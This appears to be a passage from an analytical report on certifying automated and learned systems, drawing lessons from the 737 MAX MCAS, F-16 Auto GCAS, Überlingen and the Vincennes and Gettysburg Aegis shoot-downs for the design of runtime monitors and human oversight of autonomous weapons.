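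A stricter inspector might not have stopped MCAS. The assumption that pilots would react quickly and correctly was in the FAA's own guidance, so an FAA engineer who checked Boeing's analysis against that guidance could have approved it too. Independence would have helped only if the inspector had been willing to question the guidance. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and the industry had already given reason to doubt the assumption, noting that there was no method for estimating how likely people were to make a mistake with a particular design.

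### The grounding and the reforms

An internal FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not correct the design. The agency still let the plane fly while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash.

The FAA cleared the aircraft to return to service in the United States in November 2020. The agency's summary of its review (FAA, 2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the size of the movement among the safety issues. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and shuts itself off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. They must also train for the failure in a simulator.

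In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it inside a company, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The Act also calls for safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times. In 2024 the FAA updated its rule on these assessments and required manufacturers to set up formal systems for finding and managing hazards.

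These measures address most of the failures in the MAX case, but it will take years to see whether they work. The Act set a deadline after which new airliners needed a modern system for ranking alerts, but in 2022 Congress exempted two further versions of the MAX in exchange for smaller improvements.

### Why learned components do not fit

MCAS followed a short rule that any engineer could read. A component trained on data is harder to certify, because the methods in DO-178C assume that such a rule exists. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, began working on this problem together in 2019. Their first publication, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examines why developers cannot reliably apply the existing standards to AI.

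A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image might have the requirement "detect the runway in daylight from five kilometres away". Nobody can write down every arrangement of pixels that counts as a runway, so the developers train the network on labelled pictures, which become part of the specification. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains that people cannot directly understand the resulting design or trace its details back to what the system is for. If the developers left out pictures of snow-covered runways, the network may miss those runways even though no line of code is faulty.

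The coverage tests also lose most of their value. The program that runs a neural network mainly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a tester may run nearly every statement with a single image and still know very little about how the network will handle other images.

The 3/*n* rule limits direct measurement of the failure rate. If a network makes no mistakes on a million independent test images, its error rate is probably below three per million images. For a camera that takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, that would still allow about one error every nine hours. This conversion is crude, because successive images are much alike and one wrong image may not matter, but correcting for these details would not close the gap between nine hours and a billion hours.

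*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) found no broadly accepted way to determine the failure rates of learned components. One team it mentions claimed to have done so for a safety-critical aviation task but withheld its explanation of how. Fenn and colleagues think a learned component could work alone only where the safety requirements are minimal. For more demanding uses, they consider pairing a complex function developed to level C with a simple runtime monitor developed to level A.

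### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is still a draft. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists a target of 31 December 2026.

The first edition will cover only components that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards. Developers cannot use it for anything above level C. It will not cover systems that learn by trial and error, and EUROCAE plans only a study of them for June 2027. It will also exclude cyber-security and human factors, though separate reports on both are due by the end of 2026.

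The regulators are taking a similar approach. The FAA's 2024 roadmap favours starting with low-risk uses and distinguishes components that stop learning before deployment from those that keep learning afterwards. EASA issued guidance the same year on AI that assists people or works alongside them, and proposed more formal guidance in November 2025. Both agencies expect to draw on industry standards, so the delay to ED-324 matters to them.

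The limit at level C keeps learned components out of functions whose failure is rated hazardous or catastrophic. Level C covers failures rated "major", which is how Boeing rated the failure of MCAS, so a learned version of MCAS would have been within the draft's limit. The restriction therefore depends on an accurate hazard assessment, which may in turn depend on the human factors that the first edition leaves out.

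### An assumption about the operator of a weapon

Developers of an operator-supervised weapon could easily make the same error. Suppose they consider what happens if the software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. If they assume the operator will notice and abort, they may rate the failure as moderate. They could then decide that one camera is enough and that the recognition software needs only ordinary testing. Like the Lion Air pilots, the operator would be the only protection against a failure that nobody had examined closely.

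Developers can avoid this by first rating the failure as though the operator did nothing. The rating would often be severe, and the military customer may fairly object that the operator prevents some mistakes. The developers can answer this objection by measuring how many mistakes operators prevent and giving credit for that number.

A test of how people respond to a failure has to simulate its cause, so that they face its other effects too. Boeing's simulator moved the stabiliser but left out the shaking column and the alerts. A weapons trial would repeat the mistake if it showed operators a wrong label while everything else worked normally. In combat, jamming might cause the wrong label and could also freeze the video, set off navigation warnings and cut off the officer whom the operator wanted to ask. The trial should also use ordinary operators, since the engineers who built the weapon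 know what to look for.

The developers would also have to repeat the assessment whenever the weapon's task expands. A drone that steers itself over the last 500 metres to a car the pilot has chosen might later receive software that lets it pick another car if the first one disappears. The drone could then select a target, so its old rating would no longer apply, even if the update seemed modest. Similarly, the rating for MCAS at 0.6 degrees should not have carried over to 2.5 degrees.

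The probability targets are harder to transfer. An airliner's designers can treat every crash as catastrophic, but a weapon is meant to destroy things, so the severity of a failure depends on what the weapon hits. The surroundings also affect the probability of failure. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone that lands wherever it is when it loses its radio link. This is more dangerous in a city than in a suburb, because buildings block the signal more often. The paper proposes approving a system for particular uses in particular places and widening the approval as evidence accumulates, much as regulators do with new medicines.

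An army could adopt part of this idea by approving a weapon for use against ships in open water before allowing it near a road. But Bakirtzis and colleagues rely on close monitoring after deployment, which is difficult if a drone sends back no video. An enemy can also deliberately change the conditions after the weapon is approved. And patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part, unlike the people on the road.

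Testing the operators is more manageable. The 3/*n* rule applies to people too, so to show with 95 per cent confidence that operators miss fewer than one wrong target in 100, an army would need about 300 planted targets without a miss. It could run these trials across many crews in a few weeks of exercises, but it would have to repeat them whenever an update changed what the operators see.

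## Automatic ground-collision avoidance: when the machine should overrule the person

MCAS moved the stabiliser against the pilots' wishes and caused two crashes. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on American F-16 fighters also takes control from the pilot, for a few seconds at a time, and has saved about a dozen lives.

One of them was a student who blacked out in May 2016 during a turn that pressed him into his seat with more than eight times his weight. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes how the instructor, flying nearby, kept calling "recover" over the radio as the jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. With less than four seconds left, the aircraft rolled upright and climbed away by itself.

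### How the system works

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that uses the aircraft's navigation system and a stored map of terrain heights, and needs no extra sensors. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a NASA presentation (Skoog 2009), describes how it works. The software reduces the terrain in an area ahead of the aircraft to a single outline by keeping only the highest point at each distance. It also calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a rescue began now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and then a straight climb.

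If the predicted recovery path clears the terrain by a sufficient margin, the software does nothing. When the margin is about to run out, the autopilot takes over, flies the recovery manoeuvre and gives control back to the pilot. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as the takeover approaches.

The designers gave the system three priorities, in order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the mission.
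3. Avoid collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last, although it is the system's only purpose, because an unnecessary 5 g pull could itself cause an accident, such as hitting another jet in close formation. If the system fails to act, the pilot is usually no worse off than in an F-16 without it. Skoog's first rule is therefore that the software should take over only if it is reasonably certain not to make things worse. The software also monitors its own data for faults, a safeguard that MCAS lacked when it relied on a single unchecked sensor.

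### Why pilots accepted it

Crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) cites a Pentagon study from 2005–06 which found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous ground-warning systems. Pilots who had lost consciousness could not respond to a warning, and others switched the systems off because of false alarms.

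Pilots can switch off Auto GCAS too, so its developers had to find out how early it could act without annoying them. In 1997 flight tests, pilots flew towards the ground, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety. The results suggested that an automatic recovery should begin no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still succeed. That margin has to cover all the errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted manoeuvre.

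Earlier developers had measured nuisance by height above the ground, which works badly because the time left before impact also depends on how fast the jet is descending. From 300 metres, a jet descending at 200 metres a second would hit the ground in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 20 metres a second would take 15. A system that always acted at 300 metres would keep interrupting a pilot on a low-level mission.

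Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to earn their trust. The pilots had also seen the system work. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate is below about one in 560 if the tests resembled real emergencies.

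Ordinary pilots resisted the system at first, but Skoog says in Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot* that opinion reversed within weeks of its introduction in 2014. One pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep counted three unwanted activations in his unit's 1,000 flying hours. He also described many early complaints about activations during strafing, when a pilot dives to fire at the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one of the first pilots the system saved was in a steep strafing attack.

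Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA, says it has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of the company's Israeli arm repeated those figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts may be out of date, since the laboratory's page has no date and Lockheed Martin's page still describes events of 2019 as plans.

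Also, some of these pilots might have survived without the system. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that in two incidents in 2020, pilots who had blacked out came round during the automatic pull-up and helped complete it. The Center still credited the system with saving them, which is reasonable because they might have woken too late without it.

### Überlingen: two crews, two authorities

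Airliners carry a system to prevent collisions with other aircraft, but it only advises the pilots, who do the flying. If two equipped aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate to issue instructions, called resolution advisories, for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL Boeing 757 and a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, but their collision-avoidance system commanded a climb. The cockpit transcript in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, shows that one man pointed out the command to climb and another answered, "He is guiding us down". They kept descending, and the Boeing's crew were also descending, as their own system had instructed. Eight seconds before the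 impact, the Tupolev's system commanded a faster climb. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The planes collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed its collision-avoidance system. If both crews had obeyed their systems, one plane would have climbed and the other descended. If both had followed only the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level, and they might well have missed each other.

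Each crew was following its own country's procedures, FlightGlobal reported, and neither had broken the international standard, which left the choice to the pilot's judgement. But ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, pointed out in a letter (2002) that its training guidance had said since 1997 that pilots should follow the advisory in such a conflict. Russian officials told DW that they expected their pilots to weigh both instructions before deciding. Two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided after a similar conflict in January 2001 (Albright, 2012). The investigators criticised both the ambiguous rules and Skyguide, the Swiss company that employed the controller.

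ICAO then made the priority explicit in procedures approved for 2003. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings still take precedence over it. Under another rule, controllers must not interfere once a pilot has reported following an advisory.

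ICAO gave two reasons for putting the collision-avoidance system's advisory ahead of the controller's instruction. The controller may not know about the advisory and so may contradict it, and each advisory assumes that the other aircraft will follow its own. The system has better information about one narrow question when nobody has time to discuss it, but neither reason implies that machines have better judgement in general.

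An army that lets both an operator and an automatic safeguard stop a weapon needs to set a similar rule in advance. For a drone searching a road, either should be able to stop an attack without the other being able to override it. A ship's crew under missile attack might need the opposite rule.

### A simple monitor over a complex system

Auto GCAS is an example of a runtime monitor, a simple, separately verified component that checks a complex one and overrides it when it is about to break a safety limit. Here the complex component is the pilot. Auto GCAS only has to calculate whether the aircraft can still miss the ground. It doesn't have to assess why the pilot is diving or whether the attack is a good idea. The calculation isn't trivial, but it is far simpler than flying a combat mission.

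In the version that Fenn and colleagues describe, the complex component might be a neural network. The monitor checks its inputs and outputs and switches control to a simple backup if it detects danger. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup to a high standard, so they can accept weaker evidence about the network. Fenn and colleagues think there is compelling evidence that this arrangement works in aviation, but to use it with AI, they require that the monitor detect every dangerous failure of the network in all operating conditions and that no failure of the network can disable the monitor.

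A monitor also depends on its data. On 6 January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16 not yet fitted with Auto GCAS disappeared at sea after its pilot reported a mission computer fault, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warned against blaming the loss on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from the mission computer and could not have worked if that computer had failed.

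### Limits that a monitor could enforce on a weapon

A monitor on a drone could store the boundary of the permitted area, a time limit and a maximum number of shots. It would block any weapon release outside those limits, even if the recognition software assigned the target a high confidence score. Engineers could test the monitor thoroughly because it would only have to compare a few numbers.

The boundary check would work much like Auto GCAS. If a drone needs 60 metres to turn around and its estimated position may be off by up to 40 metres, the monitor has to start the turn at least 100 metres before the boundary. If jamming then cuts off satellite navigation and the position error grows by 2 metres every second, the error will exceed 1,200 metres after ten minutes. In a square area two kilometres across, no point is more than a kilometre from the edge, so the monitor could no longer confirm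 that the drone was inside and would have to block any attack. Spoofing is worse, because false satellite signals can shift the calculated position without any sign of an error.

The other two limits, on time and number of shots, are more robust because a clock and a shot counter inside the weapon need no outside signal. When time runs out, the monitor could disarm the warhead or trigger a self-destruct device, as some munitions already do.

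### Why a monitor cannot check whether a target is lawful

The law of war forbids attacks directed at civilians. To enforce that rule, a monitor would have to distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or an army truck from a similar one carrying refugees. This is the same uncertain recognition task that made the monitor necessary. Recognition software as capable as the weapon's would be just as hard to verify, while much simpler software would probably make more mistakes. Fenn and colleagues find this circularity in proposals for self-driving cars, where engineers would need trustworthy perception to check the car's perception.

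Auto GCAS avoids the problem because mountains don't move and surveyors can map them in advance. An army could map hospitals and schools too, and have the monitor block attacks on them. But a map can't show where an ambulance will be at a given moment, or whether a soldier has just surrendered.

A monitor could also check simple physical properties of the target. The monitor on an anti-ship drone could reject any target on land, and the monitor on an anti-tank drone could reject any object too small to be a tank. These checks would prevent some mistakes, but a bus is large enough to pass the size test. Fenn and colleagues also consider a separate sensor that detects conditions known to degrade recognition, such as poor light. The monitor could then block attacks in the dark, but it would not help against a decoy nobody had anticipated.

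A second recognition program with the power to veto attacks might catch some errors, but it would not be a simple monitor and could lose users' trust. If the weapon proposed 1,000 attacks, ten of them wrong, and the second program blocked 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones, it would stop eight mistakes and about 50 legitimate attacks. About six out of seven vetoes would be false alarms. Soldiers might well switch the program off, as pilots did with the ground warnings. A boundary check would cause fewer complaints because users can see in advance where the boundary is.

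### How far the simple limits reduce the harm

Supporters of monitors can reply that limits on area, time and shots still restrict the damage. If 20 drones carry one warhead each and cannot leave one valley, they will make at most 20 attacks, all in that valley, even if the recognition software is wrong every time. Such limits are especially useful because they don't depend on the software's error rate, which is very hard to measure.

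This is a good argument for fitting monitors, but the protection depends on how tight the limits are. A fleet of 1,000 drones could still make up to 1,000 mistaken attacks. A shared counter could stop the whole fleet after the first ten shots, but it would need a radio link that an enemy can jam. Even a single attack inside the permitted area can be a disaster. A boundary around the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would not have saved the three civilians, because the operators had reportedly sent the drone there.

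Monitors may also encourage people to take more risks. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who trust Auto GCAS too much will fly more aggressively, and a commander might similarly send drones closer to a town because the software stops them from entering. It would be safer to choose the area and the number of shots by assuming that the drone may attack anything it finds there. A commander could then still approve a stretch of open sea with no civilian shipping, but probably not a street with a petrol station.

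## The Aegis system: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

Airliners and friendly aircraft often fly near warships, so limits on where a weapon may fire cannot protect all of them. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. In December 2024 another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a fighter from its own strike group. Both ships had the Aegis combat system, and in both cases the captain decided to fire.

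### How Aegis divides the work

Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. The radar can track many objects at once. The computers give each object a track number, add reports from other ships, and display the result in the combat information centre, the room where the crew direct the fighting. *Machine Failing*, a Texas National Security Review article on software and military accidents, notes that Aegis could operate at high levels of automation, from tracking a target to firing a missile at it.

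The crew choose how much of that sequence to hand over to the computer. In the more manual settings, the computer tracks objects and calculates how to hit them, but a person has to order each launch. In the most automatic setting, the crew enter criteria in advance, such as a speed and a direction of approach, and Aegis fires at anything that meets them unless a person stops it. The setting therefore determines whether Aegis is a semi-autonomous weapon or an operator-supervised autonomous one.

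### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The official account of the 1988 disaster is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It contains an investigation by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and comments by two senior officers who reviewed it, General George Crist of U.S. Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

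Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking ships in the Gulf. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the American frigate USS Stark by mistake in 1987, and the US Navy had since told its captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. Intelligence officers had warned of an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used.

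On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships, and one fired at Vincennes's helicopter. When two boats turned towards the cruiser and another American ship, Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, asked for permission to engage them and opened fire at about 6:43 UTC. *Machine Failing* places Vincennes inside Iranian territorial waters at the time. Four minutes later, Iran Air flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, and climbed towards the fight.

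| Time (UTC) | Distance in nautical miles | Recorded flight | Events on Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 | 900 feet, just after take-off | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 6:50 | 40 | Climbing | Crew members hear a report of an F-14; radio warnings continue |
| 6:51 | 28 | Climbing | Rogers obtains permission to fire if warnings fail |
| 6:52 | 20 | Passing 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
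| 6:53 | 15–16 | Climbing | A crew member soon reports a descent; Rogers decides to fire |
| 6:54:05 | 9–10 | Climbing | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 6:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the aircraft |

Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about four minutes, but by Crist's estimate he had less than one minute to make the final decision. He spent most of that time on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. One of the ship's two guns had jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, and heeled over as it turned.

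### How an airliner became a fighter

IFF (identification friend or foe) is a radio query that an aircraft answers with a code. The airliner replied in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. But an operator on Vincennes received one reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and he announced an F-14. The Mode II reply never came again, and the ship's main radar system recorded only the airliner's civil code.

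The reply probably came from another aircraft. The operator had set his equipment to query the area around Bandar Abbas, and it would keep querying that area unless he moved the setting by hand to follow the airliner. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far, so the equipment may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Investigators couldn't confirm this. If that is what happened, the operator had selected one aircraft on his screen but was querying another, and the console did not make the mismatch obvious.

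One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the room challenged the identification. Crowe argued that the mistake was not critical, because the aircraft already carried the label "unidentified assumed hostile". Local orders required ships to treat every aircraft from Iran as a presumed enemy, although many were airliners. Crist had those orders corrected.

Crowe is probably right that the airliner might have been shot down even without the F-14 report. That makes the presumption of hostility more important, because it meant that missing information was treated as evidence against the aircraft. Flight 655 did not answer the radio warnings. An attacker would have ignored them, but so might an airline crew who were talking to air traffic control and did not realise that the warnings were for them.

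### Climbing or descending

In the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator, who passed on data about aircraft, began reporting that the airliner was losing altitude. He described a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which at the airliner's speed would have been about 6,000 feet a minute. By the end he was shouting. Three other crew members also believed the airliner was descending, though it is unclear whether they had concluded this independently. The ship's tapes show that the airliner climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it.

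The tapes worked like a flight recorder. Specialists used them to reconstruct how each aircraft moved second by second and which buttons operators had pressed. Without them, investigators would have had several witnesses who agreed that the aircraft had descended, when it had not. Crowe wrongly said in his first public account that the aircraft was diving and was outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported.

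A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist offered "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people convinced that an attack is under way may reject data that do not fit and perceive what they expect. *Machine Failing* reports that later studies have challenged this and put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. One simple possibility is that somebody mistook the decreasing distance to the aircraft for its altitude.

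Another explanation is that the airliner's track number changed. *Machine Failing* summarises a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, in which Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, while a nearby ship, USS Sides, had entered it as 4131. Aegis may have merged the two tracks automatically and kept 4131. It then matched 4474 to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A crew member who asked about 4474 would have received data on an aircraft that really was descending. *Machine Failing* argues that Aegis should at least have alerted operators to the change.

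This would be a clear example of an automation surprise, but it is only a possibility. The official summary gives the airliner the number 4131 from the start. Crist also wrote that the coordinator's own console would have shown the airliner climbing, so the change of number may explain what the coordinator's colleagues believed better than it explains his own belief.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last one may have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship.

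### "Performed as designed"

Crowe concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that its sensors had collected accurate data. He pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify an aircraft's type. The press had already heard much the same from leaks, which Time summed up in the headline "Blaming Men, Not Machines."

The finding is correct but incomplete. MCAS on the 737 MAX also did what its specification required. A system can meet its specification and still present correct data in a form that people misread under pressure. Crowe partly accepted this. After a demonstration of the system, he recommended more work on its displays because the captain and his assistants had to keep shifting their attention between screens. The four large screens at the front of the room could show an aircraft's course and speed but not its current altitude, which the crew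 had to read as a number on a smaller console display.

*Machine Failing* traces the problem to the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had served on ships with earlier combat systems in the Vietnam War. He wanted the display to show how quickly an aircraft's altitude was changing, and recalls screaming at his boss about it, but he lost the argument. Operators had to work out the change themselves by subtracting readings taken at different times. Flight 655 gained roughly 270 feet every ten seconds, so at 12,000 feet two readings ten seconds apart would have differed by about 2 per cent, which would have been much easier to misread than an arrow pointing up.

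Jaffe also described how RCA wrote a specification, sent it to the Navy, and got one meeting of a few hours in response. By the time sailors used the system, it was too late to change its basic design. Testing did not make up for this. Three weeks after the disaster, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported many limitations in the testing of Aegis, including that crews could often work out roughly when a test attack would come and from which direction.

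Better displays might still have failed. Crist found that Rogers's adviser on air defence had a readout directly in front of him but did not check it because, the adviser explained, he trusted the people reporting to him. Rogers did not normally read his own console either, and his large screen was set to show the gunboats. An arrow would have helped only if somebody looked at it, which is a reason to put it where the captain could hardly miss it, or to have the system give an audible warning when a report contradicts the radar.

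The government disciplined nobody. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing of operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the official report and none to RCA.

### Gettysburg and the returning fighters

Faulty equipment misled the crew of Gettysburg much more than it had misled the crew of Vincennes. In December 2024 Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea against drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. In the early hours of 22 December, F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier after a night of strikes and air defence, and Gettysburg's crew mistook two of them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

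The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts what the crews saw. The crew of the first jet watched a missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers picked them up. About a minute later, the second crew saw another missile coming. The pilot lit his afterburners and told his colleague to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

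The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025 with heavy redactions, so outsiders can't examine all of the reasoning. The published findings describe several overlapping failures. Gettysburg's IFF had been failing intermittently, sometimes showing outdated replies and sometimes none. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down that evening from about six until just after nine UTC. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let its helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the launches. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

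These sources should have worked as a defence in depth. If the IFF missed a friendly jet, Link 16 could still have shown where it was, and the radar aircraft could have followed it back from its mission. That night, all of them were unreliable within the same few hours. The operators on duty did not know that the IFF was faulty, because nobody had properly reported the problem up the chain of command.

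### When no reply means nothing

The two jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly". What that label is worth depends on whether the IFF works.

Suppose 20 friendly aircraft and one enemy missile are approaching a ship, and a working IFF misses one friendly aircraft in 100. On average, 0.2 friendly aircraft and the missile will not reply, so the chance that an object without a reply is the missile is 1 in 1.2, or about 83 per cent. If a fault makes the IFF miss half of the friendly aircraft, ten of them will not reply, and the chance falls to 1 in 11, or 9 per cent. The figures are invented, and a real crew would also consider speed and height, but both situations look the same on a screen that shows only "unknown".

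The valve light at Three Mile Island had a similar defect, since it could signal that the valve was closed without measuring the valve's position. Gettysburg's operators needed to know whether an aircraft had not replied or the ship may have been unable to receive its reply. Designers could have the system keep testing itself against aircraft whose identity is certain, such as the ship's own helicopter, and mark every "unknown" as doubtful when those tests fail. Drones that recognise targets need the same kind of check, because a dirty camera lens might also stop the classifier from finding the markings on friendly vehicles.

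The faults in how Aegis worked with IFF affected more than one ship. One Navy officer told reporters, including The War Zone, that they existed "across the board", which makes them a common-cause failure. Another officer said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

### Training, warnings and blame

Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. An officer told investigators that he would have liked a joint exercise longer than two days, because the crews never had time to find out what did not work and try something else. The ship had taken no part in planning that night's strikes. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, who raised it with his superiors.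 While the last jets were still returning, observers on the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed.

Warnings came too late or had no effect. At 11:25 p.m. UTC the strike group's lawyer noticed that what others had labelled a cruise missile was showing as a blue track, the colour for friendly forces. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, one of the officers who could have halted the firing, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. Other calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. Gettysburg fired its two missiles within about a minute, so only an almost immediate order could have protected the second jet.

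Investigators also criticised people at several levels for failing to voice concerns and for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Psychology experiments on automation bias would lead one to expect such over-reliance. But the crew trusted the equipment partly because they wrongly believed it worked, and nobody had corrected them.

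The investigation put most of the blame on the captain and judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy relieved him about a month after the incident. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, added that he himself had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, too little backup from the crew and a lack of cohesion, but does not mention the IFF. Someone who read only the release would conclude that the Navy needed better sailors, and would not learn that it also needed better software.

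### Could automation have prevented the mistakes?

In both cases a person chose the target and ordered the attack, so a rule that merely required a human decision would have changed nothing. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, argues that as machines have taken over more tasks, operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, and their control has sometimes become meaningless. It recommends that international law require operators to have, in addition to the power to abort, an understanding of how the system selects targets and where it is weak, an adequate picture of the situation, and the ability to scrutinise the machine's output.

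Neither crew met these conditions. But passive supervision does not explain the error on Vincennes well. The crew were busy querying, reporting and shouting, and they would have done better to trust the computer's altitude data. The incident is the best case for the view that automation can correct human error in combat, because a computer can calculate whether an aircraft is climbing or descending without being affected by fear or the expectation of an attack.

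A modest addition to Aegis could have compared the crew's reports with the system's own records when Rogers turned the key, and reported that the target was climbing and sending a civil code. The missiles left the ship only 17 seconds later, but Rogers had already held fire once, at 20 miles, so he was not determined to shoot regardless of the evidence. Like the check in the F-16's ground-collision system, this one would require the computer to determine only a simple physical fact.

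A fully automatic Aegis might also have spared the airliner, depending on the rule the crew had entered. Flight 655 would not have matched a rule that required a fast descent towards the ship, but the computer would have fired under a rule that covered any aircraft from Iran that came within ten miles and ignored warnings. Automation could have corrected the false reading of altitude, but it would still have applied a presumption of hostility that was written into the rule.

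An enemy could also exploit a rule that spared any aircraft that was climbing or sending a civil code. Crowe noted that an attacker might use such a code as a disguise. Neither sign should therefore veto an attack automatically, but both are still useful to a captain who must weigh all the evidence.

On Gettysburg, automating the decision to fire could easily have made things worse. If Aegis had used the same "unknown" labels and the same faulty IFF, it might have attacked both jets and then the third, which the crew spared. Simpler automation looks more promising, such as a running count of aircraft launched and landed, sent from the carrier. This could have shown that not everyone was back on board. It would have needed a working link, but even an out-of-date count could at least have given the crew reason not to assume that the sky was clear. The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 are a harder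 test for automation, because there the computer itself labelled friendly aircraft as threats.

The conditions that Bode and Watts propose may also be impossible to meet when a real missile is less than a minute away. Commanders would then have to prevent the mistake earlier. Crowe observed that operating close to an airfield took away much of the warning time the long-range radar was supposed to provide. He blamed geography, but people had chosen to send the cruiser there and to label everything that took off as hostile.

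## The Patriot missile system: the 1991 clock error and the 2003 shoot-downs

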